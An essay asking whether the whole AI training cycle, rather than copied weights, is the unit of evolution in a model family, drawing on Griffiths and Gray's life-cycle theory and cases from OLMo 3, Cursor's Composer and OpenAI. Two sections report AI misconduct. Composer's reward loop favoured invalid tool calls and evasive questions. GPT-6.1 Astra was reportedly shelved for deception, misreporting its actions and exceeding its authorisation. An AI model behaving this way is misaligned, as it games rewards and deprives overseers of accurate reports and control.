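# Life cycles as units of evolution, and whether the AI training cycle is what persists in a model family

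## What Griffiths and Gray proposed, and how a model family is made

A unit of evolution is whatever varies, reproduces, and becomes more or less common as a population changes over the generations. Biology textbooks usually define evolution as change in gene frequencies, which makes the gene the standard candidate. In *Developmental Systems and Evolutionary Explanation* (1994), the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray proposed that the whole life cycle evolves. A life cycle is a repeating series of events that depends on genes and on much else, including the chemistry of the egg cell and the place where the organism grows up.

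AI developers also work in what looks like a cycle. They collect data, train a model on it, adjust the model's behaviour, release it, look at how people use it, and start on the next one. Successive models often share a name, such as GPT, Claude or OLMo, and people now often describe such a model family as evolving. If a family does evolve, something in it must be the unit of evolution. On Griffiths and Gray's view, the training cycle as a whole might be a better choice than the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output. The weights are the obvious choice because a developer can copy them exactly.

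### Genes and their carriers

Griffiths and Gray opposed a view best known from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He called the thing that evolves a "replicator", which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins held that replicators last, multiply and are copied accurately. No single DNA molecule lasts very long, but its sequence lasts by being copied. Dawkins called organisms "vehicles". Replicators produce them, and they help the replicators multiply by coping well with their surroundings.

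On Dawkins's view, a gene that affects how a eucalyptus tree sheds its bark is a replicator, and the tree is its vehicle. Soil, rain and sunlight make up the environment. They affect which versions of the gene leave the most copies, but the tree does not inherit them.

Dawkins had two reasons for denying that the tree is a replicator. Sexual reproduction breaks up the parent's combination of genes in every generation, so the whole combination never recurs. And a change to the tree's body, such as a lost branch, does not reappear in its seedlings. He allowed that in a species without sex the entire genome could count as a single replicator, though the organism still could not. This matters for AI because developers routinely copy a complete set of weights without any shuffling.

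The philosopher David Hull thought "vehicle" was too passive a word and replaced it with "interactor", meaning an entity that interacts with its environment in a way that makes the relevant replicators more common. Interactors can exist at any level, from a stretch of DNA that is copied more often than its neighbours to a tree. In Hull's version of the theory, genes are normally the replicators and organisms the interactors.

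### Resources, systems and processes

Griffiths and Gray started from development, the path from seed or egg to adult. They use the term "developmental resource" for anything that interacts with a developing organism and helps to produce the outcomes typical of its lineage. Genes qualify, and so do many other things. *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, a later summary of their position, lists cell membranes that act as templates for new membrane, chemical gradients in the egg, the gut microbes that a young termite picks up by eating droppings, and parental care.

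Griffiths and Gray use the eucalyptus as an example. Many eucalypts, they write, have seeds that cannot germinate until a bushfire has scorched them. A single tree can do little to cause a fire, but a population can, by covering the ground with resinous litter and shedding bark in long strips that hang from the trees. The updraught carries the burning strips off to start fires elsewhere. So the seed comes from the parent tree, and the fire comes partly from the local population. Sunlight, by contrast, is a persistent resource. It would exist if no eucalyptus had ever grown, and the tree only has to put its leaves in the light.

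Griffiths and Gray count all three as inherited, because they apply the word to any resource that is reliably present in successive generations and helps to explain why each generation resembles the last. Most biologists would not use the word so broadly. The standard reply is that genes alone carry the information for building an organism, and everything else is background.

Griffiths and Gray answer with a point from information theory. Suppose a forester plants cuttings from one tree in several soils. The genes are the same, so differences in growth carry information about the soil. If the forester plants several strains in one soil, the differences carry information about the genes. What the observer holds fixed determines which factor is the source of the information and which is the background condition. Griffiths and Gray accept that genes have a distinctive role as templates for proteins,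 but argue that this is no reason to think that only genetic change matters in evolution.

Griffiths and Gray still need a case in which something other than an organism's own genes varies, recurs in its offspring and affects their success. They compare two findings. In blowflies, a change to one letter of DNA altered an enzyme and made the flies resistant to certain insecticides. In some aphids, mothers pass on *Buchnera* bacteria that let the young live on plants they could not otherwise feed on, and aphids that lose the bacteria to antibiotics are stunted and die early. Griffiths and Gray argue that both cases show heritable variation that affects fitness, so biologists who see natural selection in the flies should also see it in the aphids. The aphid case is weaker than they need, because *Buchnera* has its own genes. It shows that an aphid inherits more than the aphid genome, but not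 that selection can work without genetic differences. The treated aphids were also sterile, so there was no bacteria-free lineage to compete with the others.

The developmental system is the full collection of resources that goes into a life cycle. Griffiths and Gray proposed that the life cycle is what evolves, rather than the system. The system is a set of things, and some of them are not replicators. Eucalypts that make better use of sunlight may spread across a continent, but their success does not produce any more sunlight, so the light cannot be a replicator. Yet the tree's use of light has an evolutionary explanation. Griffiths returned to this puzzle with another philosopher, Karola Stotz, in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*. They wrote that one could try to say that the relationship between tree and light is what gets copied. Griffiths and Gray had already considered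 that move and thought it reduced the idea of a replicator to absurdity.

Griffiths and Gray solved this by treating the unit as a process, a series of events that starts over in each generation, rather than as a set of things. For example, a seed falls, fire scorches it, the seedling roots, its leaves meet the light, and the tree matures, drops its litter and sets seed. The sun does not reproduce, but a seedling meets the light in every generation, and that event belongs to the series as much as the copying of DNA does. The order of events also matters. Fire that releases a ripe seed will kill a young seedling, so a list of ingredients would not be enough to describe the process.

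A lineage, on this account, is a series of such cycles. One or more earlier cycles cause each new one to begin, and small changes enter along the way. Evolution is the differential replication of life cycles: some variants of the cycle give rise to more descendant cycles than others do. Griffiths and Gray also put the contrast with the conventional picture in symbols. In the conventional picture organisms (O) and environment (E) change by separate rules,

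dO/dt = f(O, E)  and  dE/dt = g(E),

so that the environment acts on organisms but follows its own course. They replace this with one equation,

dŒ/dt = f(Œ, E),

where Œ stands for a whole population of developmental systems and E for the physical world outside them. The litter, the bark and the fires they feed now fall inside Œ. The slow drying of the Australian climate, which no eucalyptus brought about, stays in E.

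Treating the life cycle as the unit of evolution blurs the line between replicator and interactor, since the same cycle both copies itself and interacts with its environment. Critics have also asked whether biologists needed to change the unit, or could have kept replicators and admitted more kinds of them. That dispute bears on whether to choose the training cycle or a copied set of weights as the unit for a model family.

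### The stages of the training cycle

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers adjust its weights step by step on enormous quantities of text, and its abilities result from this adjustment rather than being written in by hand. This work has five stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What can pass to the next model |
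|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages, code, scientific papers, filtering software | A cleaned stock of text and a chosen mix | The text, the software, the rules of selection |
| Pretraining | The mix, a model design, computing time | A base model, which can continue text but is a poor assistant | The design, the code, the settings, sometimes the weights |
| Post-training | The base model, example answers, comparisons of better and worse answers, problems with checkable solutions | One or more finished models | The post-training data, the methods, text that the finished model writes |
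| Deployment | A finished model and its users | Answers, and records of use where the developer keeps them | The records, and any output that ends up in later training data |
| Feedback | Records of use, ratings, test results | Decisions and fresh data | Whatever the developer chooses to use |

Most companies keep the details private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, publishes them, so its OLMo models are the best place to see the stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the third generation. The team first gathered about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned text, then drew from it a mix of about 6 trillion. Much of the mix came from the same kinds of source that earlier open models had used. One new source was a large body of scientific papers, which the team converted from PDF to plain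 text.

Pretraining the 32-billion-weight version took most of the time. The main run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and lasted about 44 days, first on 512 specialised processors and then on 1,024. The team then did two further runs in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and merged the resulting models. These tokens included some material of the kind used in post-training, because the team wanted a base model that would respond well to that stage. A short final run taught the model to handle long documents.

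Post-training took about nine days, with several attempts at each step. The team trained the model to imitate example answers, including machine-written ones with long chains of reasoning, and then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, in this case largely ones that software could check. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, not counting the research that went into developing the recipe.

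The team used the same OLMo 3 base to produce a "Think" line, which writes out its reasoning, an "Instruct" line, which answers directly, and an "RL-Zero" line, which goes from the base model straight to reinforcement learning. The order of the steps also varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, follows the checkpoints, or saved states, that some developers release after each step. In OLMo 2 the comparison of answers came before reinforcement learning, and in Apertus 1.5, another open model, it came after. Anyone who claims that "the" training cycle repeats will have to specify how much the steps can vary.

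OLMo 3 mostly inherited methods from its predecessor, OLMo 2. Its base model came from a new pretraining run, while its reinforcement learning extended an OLMo 2 technique to new kinds of task. This would be strange parentage for a eucalyptus, as if a seedling got its way of growing from its parent but built most of its substance from scratch, but it is less strange under Griffiths and Gray's account, since they never required any particular material to pass from one cycle to the next.

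A more serious gap is that the published accounts describe a process that ends, whereas Griffiths and Gray's life cycle has to bring about another cycle. Ettinger and colleagues call their documentation the "full lifecycle" of a model, by which they mean every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency that went into creating it. The institute's announcement, Ai2's *Olmo 3*, uses the phrase "from data to deployment". A eucalyptus that grew and flowered but set no seed would have a life history but no descendants. Feedback, the last row of the table, therefore matters more than its small share of the engineering suggests, and it is the stage that the published description of OLMo covers in least detail. A new model also begins because people decide to build it, and it is not obvious that their decision is an event inside the cycle.

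### Other accounts of evolving models

Several researchers have already treated AI models as evolving populations. The work closest to the present question is *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which treats a trained model, with its weights frozen at release, as the organism. Reproduction covers further training on the same weights, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and the training of a next generation. Descendants may inherit weights, an architecture, a training recipe or a dataset. Griffiths and Gray would probably have welcomed this broad view of inheritance. But the paper counts the training of a single model as development, outside the evolutionary process, whereas for Griffiths and Gray the developmental process is what evolves.

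In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) applies population genetics to models that retrain on each other's output or combine by averaging their weights. He interprets these populations in terms of sexual and asexual reproduction. In his experiments, training a child on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents, while merged specialist language models outperformed each of their parents. The individuals in his populations are again models. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026), the lineages are of architectures, the designs on which models run, and the evidence is how much changes to a design help or harm performance.

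Two further papers take ideas from developmental biology but use them to design new systems. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) proposes an outer process that adjusts an agent's starting configuration according to how well the agent does over its whole life cycle. Each life cycle yields a single data point, so the method would need millions of simulated lives. Griffiths and Gray also use the term "life cycle", but in this proposal it means the period over which success is measured, and it is the starting configuration, which somewhat resembles a genome, that improves from one round to the next. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) draws design principles from evolutionary developmental biology. Griffiths and Gray distinguished their view from that neighbouring field, complaining that most of its members still think developmental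 systems emerge from genes alone.

A literature search found no paper that applies the life-cycle proposal itself to AI training. The application in the following sections is therefore new, and Griffiths and Gray are not responsible for it. Their definitions concern organisms, so each must be tested on AI cases before anyone relies on it there.

### What evolves and what continues

Griffiths and Gray answered the question of what evolves. Even a complete answer would leave open what has to continue for a family to remain the same family, though the two questions are easily confused.

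A lineage of eucalypts, for example, may change so much over a long enough time that botanists give its living members a new species name. The lineage is still unbroken, because each cycle started the next, and evolution consists of such change. Whether the old species has persisted is a separate question, which depends on what makes a species the same species. A population may also persist for centuries with hardly any evolution.

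The same problem is harder for model families, because the developer chooses the name. A company could release a model with a new design, new data and new weights under an old name, or carry all of these over and change the name. The name alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a family has persisted. Showing that training cycles evolve wouldn't be enough either, because an evolving lineage can split, and two families may then be equally good candidates for the continuation of the original.

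Griffiths and Stotz come closer to the question of persistence when they ask what makes a process the same process over time. They use the idea of "genidentity", on which two stages belong to the same thing because one developed out of the other, regardless of which properties they share. Some newts, for example, become able to breed while keeping their aquatic larval form, and others of the same species change shape and mature as land-living adults. Griffiths and Stotz place both kinds of life in one lineage because the animals share a single flexible strategy for dividing resources between survival and reproduction. This account explains what holds one life together and how unlike lives can belong to one lineage, but not how far a lineage can change and still deserve the same name. A reproductive strategy also has no obvious counterpart in a training run.

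Persistence therefore has to come last in judging whether the training cycle is the right unit. Most of the earlier steps also depend on the one before, since nobody can count descendants without knowing what a generation is, or sort inherited traits without a list of what each generation inherits. The steps go in this order.

1. Find the generation, by asking which stretch of the process repeats and whether a change at one stage leads to a new run through the earlier ones.
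2. List the resources that each generation draws on, including those that would exist without it.
3. Sort the traits, separating those that recur down a lineage from the accidents of a single model.
4. Test for selection, by asking whether some variants of the cycle leave more successors than others because of how they differ.
5. Draw the boundary around the cycle, and decide whether the people who start the next one stand inside it.
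6. Compare the cycle with its rivals, above all copied weights, datasets and recipes.
7. Decide on persistence: what would have to continue for a later model to belong to the same family.

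## Deciding where one generation of a model ends and the next begins

A eucalyptus depends on things that renew at very different speeds. Leaves last a year or two, fires may come decades apart, a tree can live for centuries, and the soil changes more slowly still. Anyone counting generations has to pick one of these cycles and say why it matters more than the others. Most biologists would start counting at the seed, because it carries the genes. Griffiths and Gray could not rely on that reason alone, because they also count litter and fire as part of the inheritance, and neither comes with the seed.

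AI developers have the same problem, but no seeds to mark where a new generation begins. They may keep the same filtering software for years. They pretrain rarely, because it is expensive, and post-train more often, and at least one company can update a model's weights several times a day. OLMo 3 was a new start in that it had a new base model, but its methods came from OLMo 2.

### Where a life cycle starts

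Griffiths and Gray define a life cycle as the smallest series of events that repeats in a lineage, where the repetition must be substantial but need not be exact. Each cycle must begin with a period in which the lineage rebuilds its characteristic working structures from fairly simple resources. Small variations in the resources at that point must be able to reshape the whole cycle, and the effects must reappear in descendant cycles.

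The extra conditions exclude the many things in living bodies that repeat without being generations. Each heartbeat helps cause the next but rebuilds nothing. A lizard that loses its tail can grow another from simple tissue, but a fault in the new tail does not appear in the lizard's young.

The rebuilding condition matters even more for AI. Training consists of many small adjustments, each starting from the result of the one before. Without the condition, the life cycle would be the smallest thing that repeats, a single adjustment, and a model would go through a huge number of generations before anyone used it. An adjustment only slightly alters the existing model, whereas a new pretraining run normally starts from random weights, so the developer has to build all of the model's abilities from text, code and computing time. A change to the data mix at the start can affect all of them.

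### Dawkins's bottleneck

Dawkins had a simpler answer, which was to look for a single-celled stage. In the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene* he imagined two seaweeds. Splurge-weed spreads by growing, and chunks occasionally break off and drift away. Bottle-wrack grows to a certain size and then releases single cells, each of which grows into a new plant, so its life cycle passes through a "bottleneck" one cell wide.

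A mutation in a splurge-weed cell affects only the cells that descend from it, so the next chunk to break off may be a mixture of altered and unaltered cells. In bottle-wrack, a mutation in a released cell reaches every cell of the plant that grows from it, so natural selection can act on differences between whole plants. The new plant also grows its body from the beginning, and a small change early in growth can give it a different shape. Dawkins compared this to an engineer going back to the drawing board instead of modifying an existing machine part by part.

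Griffiths and Gray kept the idea that each generation starts development over, but they rejected passing through a single cell as the criterion for a new generation. A single cell is a bottleneck for genes but not for everything else their theory counts as inherited, such as the litter that feeds a fire. Many plants also reproduce from pieces containing large numbers of cells. A new generation requires the right kind of fresh start, and passing through one cell is a common way to get it.

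Counting generations by bottlenecks can also give too many. Griffiths and Stotz raise the problem of organisms, such as the green seaweed sea lettuce, that alternate between a phase with one set of chromosomes and a phase with two. Sea lettuce's two phases look much alike and each grows from a single cell, so by Dawkins's criterion one full cycle would contain two generations. Biologists call this "alternation of generations". But a mutation that alters one phase can affect that phase again only after the lineage has passed through the other, which is a good reason to count the two phases as one cycle.

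### Hard cases from biology

Insect metamorphosis shows why this kind of reasoning is necessary. A butterfly is the same individual as the caterpillar it came from, but it could easily be mistaken for the caterpillar's offspring. Inside the chrysalis, much of the caterpillar's body breaks down, and the butterfly grows largely from small clusters of cells that the caterpillar carried but hardly used. This looks like rebuilding from simple resources, and a small change in those clusters can alter much of the adult.

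Griffiths and Gray ask whether the descendants of a variant stage go through the earlier stages again. We can call this the recapitulation test. For example, a butterfly with unusual wings lays eggs that hatch into caterpillars. The unusual wings can recur only after the lineage has gone through the caterpillar stage again, so the butterfly is a stage in a longer cycle.

They concede that the answer could be no. If variant butterflies produced more butterflies directly, with no caterpillars in between, the adult stage would be a life cycle in its own right. Some gall midges, which are tiny flies, do something like the reverse. Their larvae can produce more larvae inside their own bodies without becoming adults, sometimes for several generations, until conditions change and some larvae mature. The larvae have their own cycle within a longer one that includes adult flies. Griffiths and Gray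 expected cycles to nest like this. Cells have life cycles within organisms, and organisms may have life cycles within an insect colony.

Aphids raise a different difficulty because in summer females give birth without mating to daughters that have the same genes as their mother, apart from mutations. In 1977 the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that the whole clone is one evolutionary individual with scattered parts. On Griffiths and Gray's definition, each aphid goes through its own cycle even though the aphids in a clone have nearly the same genes. Each one has to grow its own legs, gut and mouthparts from an egg cell, and a change in that cell can affect the entire animal and her daughters.

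The aphid case has a direct counterpart in AI. A company can copy a set of weights onto thousands of machines, and the copies all belong to one generation because none of them has to develop again. Two pretraining runs that follow the same recipe are two cycles, even if they produce almost indistinguishable models.

Leaves also develop from simple tissue in a regular sequence, and a tree produces thousands of them. But new leaves grow from buds, not from earlier leaves, so a leaf with an odd shape has no descendants to inherit it. Repeated development counts as a series of generations only if it involves descent. By the same test, the experimental versions of a model that a developer trains, compares and throws away are not successive generations.

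Griffiths and Gray's last case is a rhododendron branch that touches the ground and takes root. If its connection to the old bush rots away, there are two plants. The branch had to grow new roots but already had its stems, buds and leaves, and a mutation in one root cell will not spread to the leaves. The branch therefore meets their conditions only in part. Godfrey-Smith's *Philosophy of Biology* (2018) describes a similar puzzle in quaking aspen, where hundreds or thousands of apparent trees may grow from one shared root system. Strawberry plants are a harder case, because each new plant has its own roots and the runner joining it to the old one breaks easily. Whether this is growth or reproduction seems to be a matter of degree, and a definition that fits the biology will not always give a whole number of generations.

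### Applying the test to models

Suppose a developer uses a new kind of post-training to reward a model for admitting uncertainty, and wants the next model to have the same habit. If the developer pretrains the next model from scratch, the habit can reappear only after pretraining is repeated. Post-training is then a stage in the life cycle, like the butterfly, however much it changes the model. If the developer instead continues training the released weights, the next model can keep the habit without new pretraining. Post-training, deployment and feedback then form a cycle of their own, by Griffiths and Gray's concession, and pretraining is an event in that lineage's past.

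A developer can also store the base model and post-train it again. Biology has few parallels. It is as though a breeder could make many copies of one caterpillar and raise each into a different moth. The moths would be siblings, because none descends from another. But if the breeder learned something from raising the first moth and used it on the second, a change to the method would have descendants without any new caterpillar.

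The line between fresh and continued training is not sharp. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for updating models over time, describes post-training as a long pipeline in which developers revise deployed models in successive versions. It also covers continued pretraining, which adapts an existing model to new text without starting again. In one recipe it cites, the developer raises the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) again and mixes in a small sample of the original data. Models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new text this way with almost no loss of performance on the old. A successor made like this has repeated part of the earlier stage. Griffiths and Gray require substantial repetition but give no threshold for deciding such cases.

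The survey also cites evidence that late training can weaken abilities it was not meant to change. In one set of experiments, researchers trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on a series of new tasks. The models got worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge, and the larger ones declined more. Other researchers later found that some of the loss was recoverable, and that keeping the model's lower layers fixed largely prevented it.

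Organisms usually develop from a simple start, which is why a small change can reshape a whole animal. Continued training can reshape a whole model without returning it to a simple start. The resulting model partly resembles the rooted branch, which starts out with most of its structure in place, but a change can spread through the model far more easily than through the bush.

The recapitulation test can therefore show that pretraining is no longer one of the repeated stages, but whether each further round of training is a new generation or more growth depends on how strictly one applies the rebuilding condition.

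### A family with seven releases

To illustrate the counting, an invented model family has seven releases, numbered 1.0 to 1.3 and 2.0 to 2.2, and two pretraining runs, one for each leading number. The developer may have post-trained each release afresh from the base model shared by releases with the same leading number, or continued each one from the release before. For comparison, in a third arrangement the developer pretrains every release afresh, which would need seven pretraining runs.

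| Arrangement | Pretraining runs | Generations of the whole training cycle | Generations of a separate post-training cycle | How 1.2 is related to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each release pretrained afresh | 7 | 7 | None, since post-training is only a stage | Offspring |
| Each post-trained afresh from a shared base | 2 | 2 | None if the releases share only a base; 7 if each builds on the last one's methods or feedback | Sibling, as far as the weights go |
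| Each continued from the last release | 2 | 2 | 7, in one chain of four and one of three | Offspring |

When each release is pretrained from scratch, each counts as one generation, provided that the experience of building one release leads to the next. Seven unrelated projects that a developer gave the same name would be seven cycles with no lineage. The other two arrangements need the same condition for the step between the two pretraining runs.

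When releases share a base model, whether they are separate generations depends on what passes from one to the next. Suppose the team post-trains 1.1 with methods it improved after watching people use 1.0. The improvement reaches 1.1 without a new pretraining run, so post-training counts as a separate cycle under the recapitulation test. This cycle can continue from 1.3 to 2.0, because the team can apply its methods to a new base model. If the team carried no lessons from one release to the next, the family would have two generations, one of four siblings and one of three.

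With continued training, weights pass from one release to the next, but this line breaks between 1.3 and 2.0 because 2.0 starts from a new base model. Five of the seven releases start from an earlier release, and the other two start from a base model. If a new generation requires rebuilding from simple resources, only those two began a generation, and the rest were growth.

In both arrangements with two pretraining runs, the whole training cycle has passed from parent to offspring only once, even if the developer presents the seven releases as seven steps of steady improvement. Any changes that accumulated between 1.0 and 1.3 came from post-training, so they are weak evidence that data collection and pretraining were also evolving.

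### Composer's live updates

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has updated its coding model, Composer, with reinforcement learning on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science, a site that publishes machine learning courses, dates to March 2026. In their loop, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people working with the current checkpoint, turns their responses into reward signals, calculates how to adjust all of the weights, and tests whether the new checkpoint has got worse. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one. The whole process takes about five hours.

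At one cycle every five hours, the loop could run about 270 times in the 56 days that OLMo 3 took. Five hours is the shortest interval Cursor gives, so the real number was probably lower.

Composer comes closer to a self-renewing cycle than OLMo 3 does in its published description, because feedback is built into its training process and the data for each update come from the current model's own behaviour. Jackson and colleagues explain that the loop has to be fast because training works best when the model being trained is also the one that produced the data. Each turn of the loop therefore needs new user responses, and old ones gradually become less useful.

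Cursor describes two faults that show changes carrying over within the loop. In one, the company at first discarded any example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty command to read a file. Training then pushed the model towards making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

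The second fault came from a reward that depended partly on the edits Composer made. The model could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user a question instead of writing code, so the loop steadily favoured questions. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward, and says that editing rates would otherwise have fallen steeply.

Both habits arose in reinforcement learning, and Cursor removed them by changing what it rewarded. Neither step required repeating pretraining, so by the recapitulation test, live training is a separate cycle inside the larger one. The editing fault is also an example of a small variation with a large effect, since one quirk in the reward could have changed how the model handled much of its work.

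The evidence that the loop improves the model is weaker. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and found that edits remained in people's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. The differences are modest, and the company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. These results support the claim that updates can help, but don't show that small gains keep accumulating over hundreds of turns.

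Calling each update a generation would also be generous. An update looks more like growth, since it starts from a working assistant and ends with a slightly different one, and only the feedback data has to be collected anew. Either way, the process that repeats every few hours is only part of the training cycle.

Composer's numbered versions follow a similar pattern. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* says the model was built on the same checkpoint as Composer 2, an open model called Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, also traces both versions to Kimi K2.5 and says Composer 2 was released in March. Cursor attributes the improvement in 2.5 to more training, harder practice environments and new learning methods. This matches the shared-base arrangement, and methods are probably what passes from one version to the next.

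If Composer 2 started from Moonshot's checkpoint, as Cursor says, then whatever Composer 1.5 gained from live use could not have reached it through the weights. The repaired reward rules could still have carried over, so a line of weights can end while the methods that shaped it continue.

Griffiths and Stotz have another way to find the end of a cycle, which gives a similar result here. They argue that trade-offs connect the stages of one life. An organism may accept a higher risk of cancer in old age in return for more offspring earlier, but it has no such reason to accept that risk for an unrelated organism's offspring. On this view, one life ends where a single set of trade-offs ends. The OLMo 3 team made a trade-off of this kind when it used some of its pretraining on material that would help with post-training. Moonshot had its own reasons for pretraining Kimi K2.5 as it did and no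 obvious reason to give anything up for Cursor's Composer, which suggests a boundary between the two companies' work.

The comparison with organisms is loose, because engineers choose a model's trade-offs deliberately, while those of an organism result from natural selection. Moonshot may also have expected other companies to build on an open model and designed it with them in mind.

Cursor is now training another model with SpaceXAI. If that work includes a new pretraining run, the larger cycle will have repeated, whatever version number the model gets.

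### GPT-6.1 Astra and the trouble with version numbers

Composer's version numbers can overcount or undercount generations. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 share one pretraining run, so they are not two generations of the whole cycle. Composer 1.5 was a series of live checkpoints, so counting it as one generation misses the changes between them. The matching "2.5" in Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 is also misleading, because Composer 2 is also built on Kimi K2.5.

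OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra raises this problem for an unreleased model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the release, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that gives the same basic explanation.

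Some headlines said that OpenAI had cancelled the model, and others that it had shelved it. The difference could matter a good deal for tracing the model family's lineage, though it matters little to the public. Cancelling a release does not delete the weights, and OpenAI does not say in Rai's report what it will do with them.

If OpenAI keeps training GPT-6.1's weights until the model meets its standards, the unreleased model will be the parent of a released one. A family tree based on public releases would leave out that parent. The next round of training would also start with the parent's deceptive tendencies and would have to remove them.

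If OpenAI goes back to the base model and repeats the post-training, GPT-6.1 and its replacement are siblings. The team can still use what it learned from the failed tests, so later models may inherit methods from GPT-6.1 even if none are built from its weights.

If OpenAI pretrained a replacement, the new model would belong to a new generation of the whole training cycle, and any bad habits that came from post-training would have to arise again. Any of the three routes could produce a model called GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2, or something else. Whether OpenAI's decision not to release a model counts as selection between cycles is a separate question.

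GPT-6.1 also shows that a cycle can run without a public release. OpenAI built the model, used it internally, and got feedback from tests. If the test results shape the next model, the cycle is complete, with the company's own testers in place of the public. A definition that required a public release would leave out any model that influenced its successors without reaching customers.

Rai's article calls GPT-6.1 Astra a "next-generation" model. This is normal usage for a product, but the version number is weak evidence of descent. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. The three GPT-6 models could be siblings trained from one base model. OpenAI could also have distilled the later two from Astra, or pretrained each of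 them separately. It could have made GPT-6.1 Astra by continuing to train GPT-6 Astra, or a checkpoint it never named.

Release dates don't show whether a model came from a new pretraining run either, because a large company can train several models at once. GPT-6.1 was due about a month after GPT-6 Astra, which is less time than OLMo 3 took, but work on GPT-6.1 may have started long before GPT-6 Astra came out.

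Counting the generations requires knowing which checkpoint each model started from and what its developers took from earlier models besides the weights. Ai2 publishes much of this information for OLMo. The names and dates of the four GPT-6 models in the September reports are equally consistent with one pretraining run and with four.

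## Listing what each generation draws on

A checkpoint shows where a model's weights started, but a developer can pass on many things besides weights. OLMo 3's base model started from random weights, yet it depended on existing text, software and measurements, some of which came from OLMo 2. Once we know where a generation begins, we still have to list what it used and where each item came from.

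### Four kinds of resource

Griffiths and Gray sorted developmental resources by origin. Parents provide some directly, and Griffiths and Stotz give breast milk and the mounds in which brush turkeys incubate their eggs as examples. A population makes others collectively, such as the flock that young cowbirds need to develop normal behaviour. Still others, called persistent resources, would exist even without earlier generations. The developing organism makes the rest, as when a seedling's first leaves produce the sugar that feeds the next ones.

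Some resources are hard to classify. Male scrub jays take over territories from their fathers. Griffiths and Stotz class the territory as persistent because the land doesn't depend on the jays, but a young male's access to it does depend on his father.

### Relationships to things that nobody copies

Hermit crabs protect their soft abdomens by living in empty snail shells. On Bermuda, land hermit crabs came to rely on the fossil shells of a large sea snail that had died out there. The crabs couldn't make shells and no living snails were adding new ones, so the supply shrank as old shells broke.

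Griffiths and Gray treat the crabs' shells as they treat the sunlight a eucalyptus uses. More crabs do not produce more shells, so the shell is not a replicator, though natural selection can explain why the crabs' bodies fit inside one. But each generation repeats the relationship between crab and shell, because a young crab finds a shell and moves in, as its parents did.

A critic could reply that only the crab's behaviour evolves, and that the shell is part of the environment. Griffiths and Stotz describe how Griffiths and Gray answered this objection with cases of imprinting, in which a young animal becomes attached to a habitat or host that it meets early in life. Suppose two groups of cuckoos have the same imprinting mechanism but use different host species. If one host is a better parent, the cuckoos attached to it will leave more descendants. The shared mechanism cannot explain this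 difference, but the relationship between cuckoo and host can, because chicks raised by a host tend to return to that host when they breed.

The argument works only if the attachment recurs from one generation to the next. If cuckoos chose hosts at random in each generation, some would get better hosts than others, but their offspring would not inherit the difference. A relationship can also end without any change in the animal, as it would for the Bermuda crabs if the last fossil shell broke.

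For AI, this means a developer can use the same source repeatedly without producing any of it, and this reuse can help explain what its models have in common. It also means the list needs separate entries for the source and the developer's access to it.

### An inventory of OLMo 3

Ai2 publishes enough about OLMo 3 for an outsider to draw up most of this list. The table's token counts come from Ettinger and colleagues. "Midtraining" is Ai2's name for the two later runs on 100 billion tokens each.

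| Resource | Amount | Kind | How often Ai2 renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion tokens | Persistent, but disputed | New selection for OLMo 3, ending in December 2024 |
| Scientific papers converted from PDF | 805 billion tokens | Persistent | New collection for OLMo 3, ending in December 2024 |
| Code from GitHub | 409 billion tokens | Persistent, but disputed for the same reason as web pages | Taken from another group's existing collection |
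| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion tokens | Persistent | Reused from an earlier Ai2 collection, as the sites stood in March 2023 |
| Synthetic text in midtraining | About 58 billion of 100 billion tokens | Doubtful | Mostly new, with about 17 billion tokens reused |
| Questions written by OLMo 2 | Inserted into papers that make up 16% of the long-document mix | Left by a parent | New for OLMo 3 |
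| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | One program | Left by a parent | Unchanged from OLMo 2 |
| Training code | Several public code libraries | Left by a parent | Revised as work goes on |
| Reward signals | One or more for each answer in reinforcement learning | Made by the process | Continually during that stage |
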